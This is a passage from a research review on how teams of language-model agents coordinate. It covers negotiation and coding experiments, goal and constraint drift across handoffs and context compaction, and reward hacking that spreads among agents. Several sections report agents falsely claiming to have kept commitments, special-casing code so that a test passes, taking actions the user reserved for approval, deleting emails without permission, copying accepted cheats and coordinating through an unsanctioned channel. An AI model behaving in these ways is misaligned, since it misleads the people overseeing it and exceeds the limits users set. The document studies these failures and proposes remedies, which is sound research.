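|---|---|---|
| Rounds with misaligned mental models | 37.5% | 1.0% |
| Rounds with an abandoned agreement | 14.8% | 13.8% |
| Rounds cancelled for exceeding the supply | 12.3% | 8.1% |
| Efficiency | 79.6% | 85.3% |
| Rounds with the best joint outcome | 52.9% | 50.0% |
| Poor plans repeated unchanged | 23.1% | 46.7% |

Misunderstandings about the situation almost disappeared, but the agents abandoned agreements nearly as often as before. About two thirds of the gain in efficiency came from fewer cancelled rounds. In the rounds that were not cancelled, efficiency rose only from about 91 to 93 per cent. The agents reached the best joint outcome no more often than before.

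They also became twice as likely to stick with a plan that was valid but poor. Yao and colleagues suggest that agents with full information settled on a plan early and saw no reason to reopen it. These agents were too loose with some agreements and too rigid with others. In both theories of joint action, partners commit mainly to the shared goal, and Grosz and Kraus expect them to revise the steps as they learn more.

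Misaligned mental models nearly disappeared, but part of this improvement may come from removing a confusion over names. Both agents had projects called project_a, project_b and project_c, but with different requirements. In one game, the agents argued about what project_c needed, each correctly quoting its own instructions. Showing both lists of requirements clears up this confusion at once.

The two most important rows also depend on a language model's reading of the transcripts. On 40 rounds that people also labelled, its chance-corrected agreement with them was 0.53 for misaligned models and 0.63 for abandoned agreements, where 1 is perfect. People found only eight abandoned agreements in that sample. The abandoned-agreement label also covers an agent that says it is "leaning toward" one resource and then buys another, even if its partner never accepted anything.

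The estimate of the small drop in abandoned agreements is also imprecise. Each condition had 480 rounds, so 14.8 and 13.8 per cent correspond to about 71 and 66 rounds. The standard error of the difference is about 2.3 points if the rounds are independent, so the data are compatible with a real fall of as much as 5 points, or a third of the original rate. It is therefore safer to say that disclosure improved understanding much more than it helped agents keep agreements, rather than that it did not help them keep agreements at all. The figure for repeated plans is less certain than the figure for abandoned agreements, because it covers only rounds in which the agents faced the same projects again after a poor result.

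Yao and colleagues say they chose this pairing because it was the weakest combination of two different models when goals conflicted most, but in their results Qwen with Claude was weaker, at 63.8 per cent efficiency against 74.0. The result may not hold for other pairings or for stronger models. In ordinary games with fully compatible goals, copies of Qwen 3.6 Plus reached the best joint outcome in 79.2 per cent of rounds, compared with 43.8 per cent for copies of Qwen 3.5 Flash.

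The instructions included what each agent wanted, but not what the agents had agreed. A more direct test would repeat the accepted split just before each agent places its order, with a reminder such as "You agreed to take 8 wood and 2 stone." If broken agreements became rare, the problem would mostly be memory. If agents still broke their agreements, the builder would need a way to enforce them.

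### Coding partners on separate branches

In the negotiation game, an agent might break an agreement to score more points. Two programmers working on the same software have no such motive, because both lose if their changes don't work together. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of coding agents in this situation, using 652 tasks based on 12 open-source projects.

Each of two agents gets one feature to add and can see only its own feature's description. The features are compatible, but they often require changes to the same lines of code. The agents work on separate copies of the software and can message each other at any time, but they cannot see each other's copies. A program then merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. The pair succeeds only if all the tests pass. For comparison, a single agent gets both features and works on one copy.

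| Model | One agent adds both features | Two agents add one each | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 28.1% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.1% | 25.8% | 45% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36.2% | 14.0% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 21.6% | 13.3% | 38% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6.3% | 4.6% | 27% |

These percentages are calculated from the published counts of solved tasks. The paper's abstract gives an average loss of 30 per cent, but every model here except the weakest lost more than that. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so their success rates are a poor guide to what current coding agents can do.

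The comparison with a single agent also reflects more than poor teamwork. A single agent never has to merge two sets of changes, and it can test the whole program as it works. The paired agents also could not read each other's code, as human programmers on separate branches normally can. The experiment therefore shows how badly agents cope when they have to rely on what their partner tells them.

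When software repaired conflicting edits, messages between agents did not raise the success rate. GPT-5 pairs solved 27.9 per cent of tasks with or without messages, and Claude pairs solved 25.9 per cent with them and 27.3 per cent without. With an ordinary merge without repairs, messages raised GPT-5 pairs' success rate from 13.9 to 20.4 per cent. The agents used messages to avoid editing the same lines, but the repair software could fix many of the conflicts that such edits caused.

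The agents were worse at agreeing on what the code should do. One pair had to add two options to a function that groups items. They exchanged ten messages totalling more than 3,000 words, mostly about which lines to edit. The first agent said the case_sensitive option should be off by default. The second later reported it as on, and neither noticed the difference. A read-back of the setting would have exposed it. The instructions probably contributed, because they repeatedly required agents to specify files and line numbers but never to agree on how the features should behave.

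### Why the coding pairs failed

To find the causes, Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed attempts and assigned each to one of three categories:

| Cause | Share | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong expectations | 42% | One agent clearly explained its work, but the other acted as if that work was not happening. |
| Broken commitments | 32% | An agent did not do what it had promised. |
| Poor communication | 26% | Agents left questions unanswered or gave vague or missing information. |

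With only 50 cases, each cause's share could easily be off by 12 percentage points or more, so the order of the causes is uncertain. Assigning a cause to each failure also required judgement, since an agent that ignores its partner's plan may also be breaking a promise to work around it. Still, about three quarters of the failures involved something other than a lack of clear communication.

In one case of wrong expectations, agent A said that it would call a function that agent B was writing, and B said where it would put the related code. A received this information but proceeded as if B's code would not exist. Khatua and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that training models to distrust claims they cannot check may make this problem worse, because an agent on a separate branch cannot check its partner's claims.

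Agents that broke commitments often reported that they had kept them. One agent promised to add two settings, then ticked both off as done. The merged code contained only one, and the tests failed. Under the theory of joint intention, an agent should tell its partner when its part is finished so that the partner can rely on it. A false report misleads the partner, usually unintentionally, and is more damaging than silence because it gives the partner a reason to stop checking.

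Adding agents seemed to make coordination harder. In a small experiment on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6 per cent with two agents to 46.5 with three and 30.0 with four. Some of this drop would be unavoidable if each extra agent brought another feature that had to work.

Pairs that planned in their first message had conflicting edits in 29.4 per cent of cases, compared with 51.5 per cent for other pairs. Successful pairs also tended to name exact lines and confirm who would do what. These are correlations, so pairs may have planned well because the task was easier to divide. Khatua and colleagues recommend that agents paste the relevant code into their messages and check that the parts fit before saying the work is finished. The partner could then compare the pasted code with its own, though a pasted line could still disappear before the merge.

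### Making an agreement bind

The simplest remedy is to tell agents to communicate better, but results are mixed. Yao and colleagues tested this in 20 of the most competitive negotiation games between Qwen and Claude. When they told the agents to begin by describing their projects, the share of rounds cancelled fell from 28.7 to 17.5 per cent, and the share with the best joint outcome rose from 20.7 to 28.8 per cent. When they instead told the agents to reason about their partner's goals, the share with the best joint outcome fell to 16.3 per cent. With so few games, any of these differences could be due to chance. Khatua and colleagues found that refining the agents' instructions brought only marginal improvements.

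A stronger approach is to prevent individual agents from deciding on the final action alone. *CoAct* distinguishes between actions that only gather information, such as a search, and stateful actions, which change something that others can see or use. Agents search and calculate independently and write the findings that matter for the decision to a shared memory, but they must select every stateful action together.

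Under a similar rule in the negotiation game, a program could submit the split that both agents had accepted. Agent B could then have reconsidered the wood only by reopening the negotiation, when A could still object. The agreement would hold even if B forgot it or later calculated differently.

CoAct did better than a single agent, agents working in parallel without communicating, and agents talking freely. The tests covered mathematics, web research, financial analysis and helping users with tasks that change records or settings. CoAct also used fewer tokens on communication than free discussion. None of the three comparisons separates the effect of joint selection from that of the shared memory, so the improvement cannot be credited to binding agreements alone. Adding agents or using a stronger model sometimes failed to help.

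*GenCoord* (2026) takes another approach, for agents that control physical actions. A commitment states who performs each step, what one agent hands to another, and what the receiver must achieve with it. Programmed skills carry out the steps that the models choose, and the system checks the physical result for whether the promised actions took place. One commitment can cover several steps, so the agents make new decisions less often and have fewer chances to make a new plan without regard to the old one, as B did.

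GenCoord also checks separately whether the agents kept the commitment and whether they completed the task. This matters because agents can faithfully carry out a bad plan. Enforcement would have saved the round that B ruined, but it would also have bound the fully informed agents to the poor plans they kept repeating. A binding agreement therefore needs a rule for ending it. The joint persistent goal suggests a suitable one, in which an agent that finds a problem can stop the plan but must tell its partner before either of them acts on something else.

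## Agreement among agents and agreement with the assigned goal

Agents that keep every agreement can still work towards something the user never asked for. It helps to separate three relations:

- agreement, when the agents give the same account of the goal;
- pursuit, when each agent's actions serve that goal;
- fidelity, when the goal is the one the user set.

The broken promises in the negotiation and coding experiments were failures of pursuit. A team can have both agreement and pursuit without fidelity.

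### Passing the test without fixing the fault

Suppose a user of the accounting program writes, "Discounted invoices come out a penny short. Please fix this." The one test that covers the problem expects £90.00 for a £100 invoice with 10 per cent off, but the program returns £89.99. The planner tells the worker to make the failing test pass. The worker adds a line that returns £90.00 whenever the invoice is for £100 and the discount is 10 per cent. The reviewer runs the tests, sees them all pass and approves the change.

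All three agents would say that the goal was to make the test pass, and each did its part, but a £200 invoice still comes out a penny short. A read-back of the planner's order and a state assertion reporting no failing tests would both have been correct. The goal changed when the planner turned the user's request into a task, so someone has to compare the work with the original request.

Pursuit of the goal can also fail on its own. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes goal drift in a team as an agent putting its role's objective above the overall task. Commonly, a verifier rejects results that already meet the goal, because its role is to admit only answers beyond doubt. Fidelity to the goal sometimes depends on disagreement. If the worker had insisted on repairing the rounding when the planner wanted only a passing test, the agents would have agreed less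 but served the user better.

### How delegation changes a request

Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delegation*, found agents changing the user's question. They asked four models for facts such as the release years of books. In one setup, a single agent searched the web. In another, an orchestrator had to pass each question to a separate copy of the model, which did the searching. One question was about *The Night We Met*, a 2026 book. GPT-5, as orchestrator, asked for the release year of the song of the same name. The second agent answered 2015, which was correct for the song but not for the book the user had asked about.

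Such mistakes were most common when the orchestrator didn't know the item. When GPT-5 added the kind of work a title referred to, it was right 93 per cent of the time for books published before its training data ended and 6 per cent of the time for newer ones. Across all models and topics, the single agent and the delegating team both scored 77 per cent on older facts, but on newer ones the single agent scored 75 per cent and the team 66 per cent. Altered questions explain only part of that gap, because delegation also kept the orchestrator from seeing failed searches.

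Users also set limits on how agents may reach a goal, and agents can stop following these limits while still pursuing the goal. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) calls this constraint drift, where safety-critical limits stated at the start lose their force during a run. The largest test, *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), uses 600 ordinary office tasks in which the user reserves some actions for later approval and nobody tries to trick the agents. For example, an agent with access to a fax tool might have to draft a referral letter.

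Averaged over five models, single agents took a reserved action in 0.4 per cent of tasks, networks of equal peers in 0.7 per cent, and teams with supervisors in 11.7 per cent. Teams with supervisors also completed more of the required work (97.1 per cent of tasks, compared with 86.1 per cent for peers). The rate of reserved actions rose from 2.7 per cent with one level of supervisors to 19.8 per cent with three. Deeper teams also had more handoffs and tool calls, so depth itself may not be the cause.

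Xu and colleagues conclude that the user's limits get lost when agents restate the task, mostly at the first handoff. Their own results support this less well than they suggest. A language model judged whether the limit had reached the acting agent intact. These are averages over the four kinds of supervised team, calculated from the published results:

| Model | Limit weakened or lost | Reserved action taken |
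|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.5% | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 9.7% | 17.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 1.7% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.6% | 14.3% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 1.2% | 16.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol leading GPT-5.4 Nano | 50.9% | 24.9% |

GPT-5.6 Sol lost the limit most often but overstepped least. For Nano, Gemini and Qwen, at least four fifths of the tasks with a reserved action had no recorded loss. The judge caught 83 per cent of losses in a check against human labels, so it probably didn't miss most of them. Many workers probably received the limit and acted anyway. A worker may take its supervisor's order as the permission that the user withheld, although the study didn't test this. The last row fits Xu and colleagues' explanation better, since a leader that drops limits is much more dangerous when its workers are less cautious.

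They also compared two safeguards. In the first, a separate program derived a list of permitted actions from the user's original request and checked every tool call against it. This reduced reserved actions for all six combinations of models, blocked at most 3.5 per cent of required calls and lowered completion by 1.6 points overall. In the second, each agent passed a list of permissions to the next and could only narrow it. This eliminated reserved actions but blocked up to 54.5 per cent of required calls, because agents early in the chain couldn't foresee what later ones would need.

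### What summaries leave out

A single agent also hands work over when its context fills up. In a process called compaction, the program has the model write a summary, clears the context and continues from the summary. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to suggest emails to delete but not to delete any until told. It deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions, but afterwards it deleted emails without permission in 30.

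The summary kept the user's restriction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the restriction was missing (37 per cent) and in 2 of the 25 where it survived (8 per cent). When the user repeated the restriction straight after compaction, unauthorised deletions fell from 30 sessions to 13. In at least one session the summary had also changed the goal from suggesting deletions to carrying them out.

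*Governance Decay* (2026) gives stronger evidence that the missing text causes the violations. Across seven models, no agent broke a policy that was in its full context, but 30 per cent did after one compaction. With one model, the researchers edited the summary. Agents broke the policy in 60 per cent of runs when the summary left it out and in none when the researchers put it back.

Summaries vary widely in how many instructions they keep. Wang and colleagues inserted instructions into long histories, and the summaries kept 17 per cent of the instructions on average. Some of these were chat histories that the researchers built by joining about 128 unrelated conversations. For restrictions that arose naturally in coding tasks, no method kept more than 28.6 per cent. But *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 44 real sessions between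 users and coding agents and found that summaries kept 81 per cent of 269 user instructions.

The summaries lost 6.2 per cent of instructions about what to build, but 35.9 per cent of those about how to work and 36.8 per cent of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often work out what it is building by reading its own files, but an instruction not to touch a folder may exist only in the conversation. In the invoice example, a summary would probably keep "make the discount test pass" and might well lose "don't write code for particular invoices".

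Repeated summaries make this worse. In a separate test, Salle and colleagues had agents rebuild existing programs under three rules against cheating. An average of 0.9 rules were missing from the first summary, 1.9 from the tenth and 2.7 from the thirtieth. GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.7 rules per summary and Claude Opus 4.6 only 0.5. But the cheating in these runs began before the first summary, so the missing rules can't explain why it started.

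One remedy is to write each summary from the original record instead of from the last summary. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* tested this in the chains of game players that left notes for one another. With notes of the same length, it recovered 70 to 82 per cent of the loss in the worlds where the loss was greatest. Those notes carried knowledge that the agents had worked out, not a user's goal, but a goal should be easier to preserve because its original wording exists from the start. Wang and colleagues kept instructions in a separate list and attached it to every summary, which preserved more than 90 per cent of the instructions. Extra demands on agents during a handoff do not always damage the message. In *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026), agents rewrote a complete message at each step of a chain, and giving strong models more to think about as they did so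 changed the message's fidelity by no more than 1.8 points.

### When the words survive but the force does not

A handoff can mention a restriction and still cancel it. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, a reviewer correctly noted that a document needed security approval before anyone sent it. The handoff called the approval a formality that should not hold up the deadline, and the next agent then asked to send the document. Comparing the topics of the two messages would miss this change, because both mention the missing approval.

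The study varied how the handoff described such restrictions. When the handoff left a later agent to sort out the approval, the restriction lost its force in 76.7 per cent of cases, and the next agent chose a forbidden action in 60.8 per cent. Repeated compression made the restriction lose its force more often (97.2 per cent) but led to fewer forbidden actions (31.9 per cent). The researchers designed these handoffs to cause losses, so the rates don't estimate how often ordinary teams fail. The rate of forbidden actions also varied by model, from zero for GPT-5.4-mini to 58.3 per cent for one version of DeepSeek.

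Restoring the full restriction in 64 damaged handoffs, including who could lift it and what to do in the meantime, reduced forbidden actions from 85.2 per cent to zero. Leaving the handoffs damaged but telling the next agent to check for authorisation reduced them to 1.6 per cent. However, the reminder protects only the agent that receives it, and an agent further down the chain would inherit the same misleading record.

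Keeping the assigned goal in an agent's instructions may not be enough if the work so far has pursued a different goal. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had models run a simulated investment fund with instructions to maximise profit, while messages urged them to cut emissions. Newer models kept to the profit goal for all 30 steps, but the older GPT-4o-mini drifted. The researchers then gave GPT-4o-mini's history to the newer models and let them continue for 10 steps, with the original goal still in their instructions.

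Qwen3-235B and the ordinary version of Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly continued the earlier drift away from the user's goal. Versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini that reasoned before acting generally named the right goal but had trouble following it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it. In a related test, models put new money into profitable stocks but kept the unsuitable ones they had inherited. Every run in the main test continued from the same drifted history, so the exact pattern may not generalise. Still, several models did not fully act on the user's goal, even though it was in their contexts and some could state it.

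### How a cheat becomes a team's normal practice

The histories in that experiment passed from one agent to its successor. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied agents that could see one another's work. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Vaid ran 17 experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents, and wrote down the design and predictions of each experiment in advance.

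The task closely resembles the invoice example. Each agent got a programming problem with one wrong expected answer in its tests, so every correct program failed. The instructions forbade writing code for particular test inputs and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could honestly submit a correct program that failed or report the faulty test, or it could cheat by making its program return the wrong answer.

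Working alone, 7 per cent of agents cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of what teammates had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. Once that record contained an accepted cheat, 94 per cent of the agents that saw it cheated, against 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. These figures seem to come from live teams, where a problem that invites cheating would produce both the first cheat and the later ones. A cleaner comparison comes from an experiment in which Vaid chose how many accepted cheats to put in the record:

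| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

A single example therefore had a large effect, but GPT-5.6-luna often cheated without one. Much of this cheating came from a sentence in the team's instructions stating that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of 68 single agents that read this sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and did not read it. The sentence was true and did not permit cheating, but agents could learn from it what the system rewarded.

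Rejecting the cheat gave only weak protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34 per cent of the agents that then saw the cheats also cheated. In another, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent when agents saw an added note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater. Agents could still read the rejected code, which showed how to pass the test.

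Vaid offers two explanations, which can both be true. An agent may take an accepted cheat as permission, or the cheat may show it a method it would not have found. The sentence about acceptance supports the first explanation, because it contained no method. Agents also copied rejected cheats, which supports the second. So does an experiment in which cheating among single agents rose from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60 when they saw a working cheat with no author or label. Telling them that an accepted teammate had written it made no further difference.

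Agents can come to share a practice without anyone arguing for it. When the cheater recommended the cheat in the team chat, the number of agents that copied it hardly changed (53 of 84, against 54 without the message). Most agents copied the cheat even though all of them had the same written rule against cheating. The practice also depended heavily on context. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70 per cent of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. This suggests that written notes can fail to pass on a bad habit, just as they can fail to pass on a user's restrictions.

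Cheating also spread through larger groups. Vaid built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours, with no labels showing what the system had accepted. One planted agent cheated every time. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Where honest agents stayed silent, the share of all agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three more rounds. This all happened on one of the two problems tested. On the other, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the network result is weak evidence of how often cheating would spread in other work.

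Not all models behave this way. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. About 80 per cent of the agents in the study ran on GPT-5.6-luna, and all the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test.

Similar behaviour has appeared outside Vaid's experiments. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, false proofs spread among agents working on mathematics through a shared library that automatically stored every accepted proof. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI agents in an evaluation had coordinated through an unsanctioned shared channel.

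### Whether a shared record keeps a team to its goal

The argument for a shared record of the user's goal is that the agents and the user can all check the work against the same words. The experiments support part of this, but they tested only limits on what agents may do. Restoring a missing restriction sharply reduced violations in synthetic handoffs and in single agents after compaction, and checking actions against the original request worked in supervised teams. Checking work against the goal itself is harder, because a list of forbidden tools would not have caught the invoice code.

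The argument against is that the same channel also carries whatever else agents put into it. In Vaid's experiments, the instructions included the rule, but the record of accepted work led agents to break it. The record can also carry corrections, but their effect depends on when and where they appear. When the cheat had no label, 20 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning in the team chat that named the faulty test and the rule, compared with 82 per cent when the same warning came after the system had accepted the cheat. In a group with one cheater and no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. An honest agent's note placed in the record, beside its own code, had almost no effect.

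I would therefore keep the user's request in the user's own words, separate from the agents' work, where agents can read it but not edit it. The check that accepts work should also test something the agents haven't seen, such as the £200 invoice. Vaid similarly recommends that a system accept code only after it passes hidden tests, but did not test that rule, or whether deleting a rejected cheat from the record stops the cheat from spreading.

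These studies also do not test the claim that people can use such a record to notice when a team is departing from its assigned goal. A person who read only "all tests pass" in the accounting team's record would have no reason to object. They would need to see the original request alongside the changed code and have time to compare them.

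## Whether agents hold a shared model or only produce matching text

The planner, worker and reviewer in the accounting team would all have described their goal in the same words. A sceptic can ask whether matching descriptions are evidence of a shared mental model at all. The argument runs as follows:

1. A shared mental model is a state that guides what each member predicts and does, including in situations that nobody described in advance.
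2. Agents' reports can match for other reasons, because the agents copy the same text or are instances of the same trained model.
3. The measures in use mostly compare reports.
4. So a high score on these measures does not establish that agents share a model.

The conclusion concerns the evidence. Agents could share a model even if the usual scores can't confirm it.

### Coordination that survives a change of conditions

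One objection is that the first premise is too strict. Psychologists proposed shared mental models to explain how expert crews coordinated without talking, and they never observed the models directly. On this functional view, the mover and the tester in the online shop share a mental model if they reliably stop and start at the right moments.

The sceptic can accept that and still ask when the coordination is reliable. Agents that coordinate well only with a familiar partner, or only when the task is worded a particular way, will fail when that partner or wording changes.

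Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested this with a small game in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. The pair wins 10 points for a right guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can switch a light on or off without losing points, but the players have never agreed what the light means. She can also give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal. If Bob is equally likely to read the light either way, signalling earns 0 on average (half of 10 minus half of 10). Removing the wall earns a certain 5, so it is the better choice with a stranger.

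Gemini 3 Pro consistently lit the lamp to mean a cat. This convention worked when it played with copies of itself but failed with other models. In one game, Gemini wrote that there was no inherent reason to prefer either meaning and lit the lamp for a cat anyway. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, wrote that the "natural convention" was for a light to mean a dog.

The researchers then renamed the signals "red light" and "blue light", or translated the game into German. The payoffs stayed the same, but the models' choices changed. GPT models removed the wall more often with the coloured lights, while the small Qwen3-14B did so less often. The models did worse when told that their partner was an identical copy. GPT-5.2's rate of removing the wall fell from about 75 per cent to about 5 per cent. The rest of the time, it relied on a convention that it did not have, switching the light on for both animals,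 which gave Bob no information.

A later study that shares two authors with that one, *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026), had much better results. The researchers gave models up to two hours to write and test a program that plays a cooperative game, then paired programs from separate runs that had started from differently worded prompts. In one layout of a cooking game, players have to form a convention as they play. Programs trained with copies of themselves by ordinary reinforcement learning scored 194 with those copies, but −30 with partners from other training runs. Claude Fable 5.1's programs scored 231 with copies of themselves and 218 with partners from other runs. Programs by different models also worked together, including on two new layouts that the researchers designed.

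The card game Hanabi provides a more direct test of whether shared text guides action. Players see everyone's cards except their own and give one another a limited number of hints. The researchers gave the models a written description of conventions human players use, then paired their programs with a bot that follows those conventions. Fable's average score with the bot rose from 14.9 to 20.3, close to the 21.1 the bot gets with a copy of itself. With other bots, trained on records of human games, the same description slightly lowered Fable's score, from 19.3 to 18.2. The description therefore helped Fable work with a partner that followed those conventions and was not a copy of the model.

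These programs run without further calls to the model, so the result doesn't show that agents coordinate as well when they act and talk live. It is also unclear how much of the improvement over the cat-and-dog game comes from better models and how much from the chance to test and revise. Chirra and colleagues found that revision seemed essential to consistently good results. Newer models were not reliably better at the cat-and-dog game, where GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2.

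### How often copies agree without talking

The economist Thomas Schelling observed that people can often coordinate without communicating by choosing an option that stands out, called a focal point. For example, two people who have to meet in Paris might both go to the Eiffel Tower. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) used this idea in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* to measure how much agreement exists before any conversation. They gave 301 people and 16 models twelve open questions, such as naming any city or any colour, and did not let them communicate. Some only had to answer, some had to match another participant's answer, and some had to give a different one.

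| Pair | Share of matching answers, no reason to match | Asked to match | Asked to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

Copies matched far more often than people did, and most of that agreement existed before they had any reason to match. This supports the second premise. If a builder measured 72 per cent agreement after a discussion, all of that agreement could have come from the models' training.

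The rest of the agreement comes from models choosing an answer that another player would probably choose too. When models simply had to name a positive number, 5.8 per cent of answers were 1, but when they had to match, 78.8 per cent were. The table may understate this effect, because only the instructions for matching and differing told models to think thoroughly. When Ballestero and colleagues added that advice to the plain question, agreement between copies fell from 57 to 45 per cent for the 14 models that were still available. Those models matched about 73 per cent of the time when asked to, so trying to match raised agreement by about 28 points.

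Telling a model that its partner was a copy of itself had little effect. It raised matching and reduced unwanted matches by about 2 points each. In their written reasoning, the models often discussed what another player would choose, so a complete failure to consider the partner does not explain the small effect.

The last column matters for teams that divide up work. Two agents that pick tasks from a list without communicating need to pick different ones, and copies of the same model are bad at this. Gemma3-27B gave the same answer as its copy 93 per cent of the time even when the instructions rewarded different answers. A similarity score would count this as a strongly shared model.

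*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) found less of an advantage over people, using two older sets of multiple-choice questions. Models agreed more often than people when just picking an answer. When asked to coordinate, they were competitive with people on one set and clearly worse on the other, where the obvious choice often depended on culture. More reasoning did not help. GPT-oss-120B often wrote an elaborate justification and then took the first option in a list that the researchers had shuffled. Two agents that both pick the first option share a method, but they will disagree whenever their lists start with different options.

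Researchers need a version of the same task without communication to separate what agents have in common at the start from what they learn in conversation. They can also give each team randomly chosen facts that the agents could not have learned in training, then compare each agent's account with that of an agent from another team. If real partners match on 85 per cent of these facts and agents from different teams match on 80 per cent, only 5 percentage points could have come from what the partners told each other or read together. Pairing different models also helps, but it is not a complete control because different models also start with much in common, as the table shows.

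### Coordination measured without any reports

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, looks for coordination in what agents do, without using their reports. Ten agents each guess a whole number, and the guesses must add up to a hidden target. The agents don't see one another's guesses or know how many others there are. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

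Identical agents can get stuck in this game. If the target is 63 and all ten guess 6, the total is 60 and the feedback is "too low". If they all move to 7, the total is 70 and the feedback is "too high". They succeed only if some guess differently, for example if three guess 7 and seven stay at 6.

Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions. In the first, agents received only the rules. In the second, each agent also received a persona with a name, an occupation and personality traits. The third added an instruction to think about what other agents might do.

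The analysis asks how well the agents' present guesses predict what comes next, and divides that information into parts. For two agents, A and B,

predictive information = unique to A + unique to B + redundancy + synergy.

Redundancy is information that either agent's guess provides on its own. Synergy is information available only from both guesses together. In the earlier connector example, neither the order nor the delivery alone revealed whether the two connectors matched. Riedl also tested whether the group's error predicted the group's next error better than the individual guesses did.

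Such patterns can arise by chance, so he compared them with shuffled data. One shuffle swapped guesses between agents, which destroys stable roles. Another shifted each agent's guesses in time, which keeps the agent's own pattern but breaks its alignment with the others.

The tests found synergy in every condition when combined over all groups. Only about 3.5 per cent of individual groups passed the usual 5 per cent threshold on the group-error test, which is no more than chance would produce, so the combined tests are evidence of synergy overall but not much evidence about any particular group. The conditions differed more clearly on another measure, where sets of three agents helped predict the group's next error only when the instructions told agents to think about the others. Agents in that condition also differed most consistently from one another, as they would if they had settled into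 roles.

However, the groups' success rates did not differ significantly between the three conditions. In a regression, neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with more of both did better (p = 0.014). *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) describes this as a finding that performance improves only when both are present. That is a strong conclusion to draw from one statistical interaction in one game, and Riedl himself notes that synergy, redundancy and performance are hard to separate.

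The agents exchanged no messages, so matching text can't explain their coordination. It also doesn't require them to model one another. Riedl points out that similar structure arises in very simple systems, and these agents were copies responding to the same feedback. The experiment is better evidence that an instruction can change how a group coordinates than that its members understand each other.

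### Beliefs inside a model

Researchers can also look for beliefs in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes its input. They usually use a probe, a small classifier trained to recover a fact from those numbers. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) reports that probes could recover both a character's belief and an all-knowing observer's belief from the activations of two small models, though the observer's was easier to recover. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) reports similar results for a model that processes video. But a probe may recover information that the model never uses, so a stronger test is to change the activations and see whether the model's answer changes.

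Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, used the best-known test of theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe. In the test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. To say where Sally will look, a reader has to distinguish her outdated belief from the marble's real position.

The researchers worked mainly with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an older model whose internals are open to inspection, and focused on its attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to the current one. They ran the model on pairs of matched stories and replaced one head's output in the first story with its output in the second. One group of heads signaled whether a belief no longer matched reality. A mostly separate group, later in the model, retrieved the old or the new location accordingly.

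The signalling heads were not specific to minds. Largely the same ones responded when a photograph no longer matched a changed scene, and when a Python program kept a copy of a list whose original had changed. The researchers then took the typical difference in these heads' activity between outdated and up-to-date cases and added it while the model read a new story. On belief stories, they measured how far this moved the model's preference towards the other answer, in the units of its internal scores for the next word:

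| Source of the added signal | Shift towards the other answer |
|---|---|
| Photographs | 23.2 |
| Beliefs | 20.9 |
| Python code | 15.6 |

Reversing the signal reversed the effect. The signal transferred more weakly to the other tasks. On code, for instance, the signal from belief stories had 36 per cent of the effect of the one from code.

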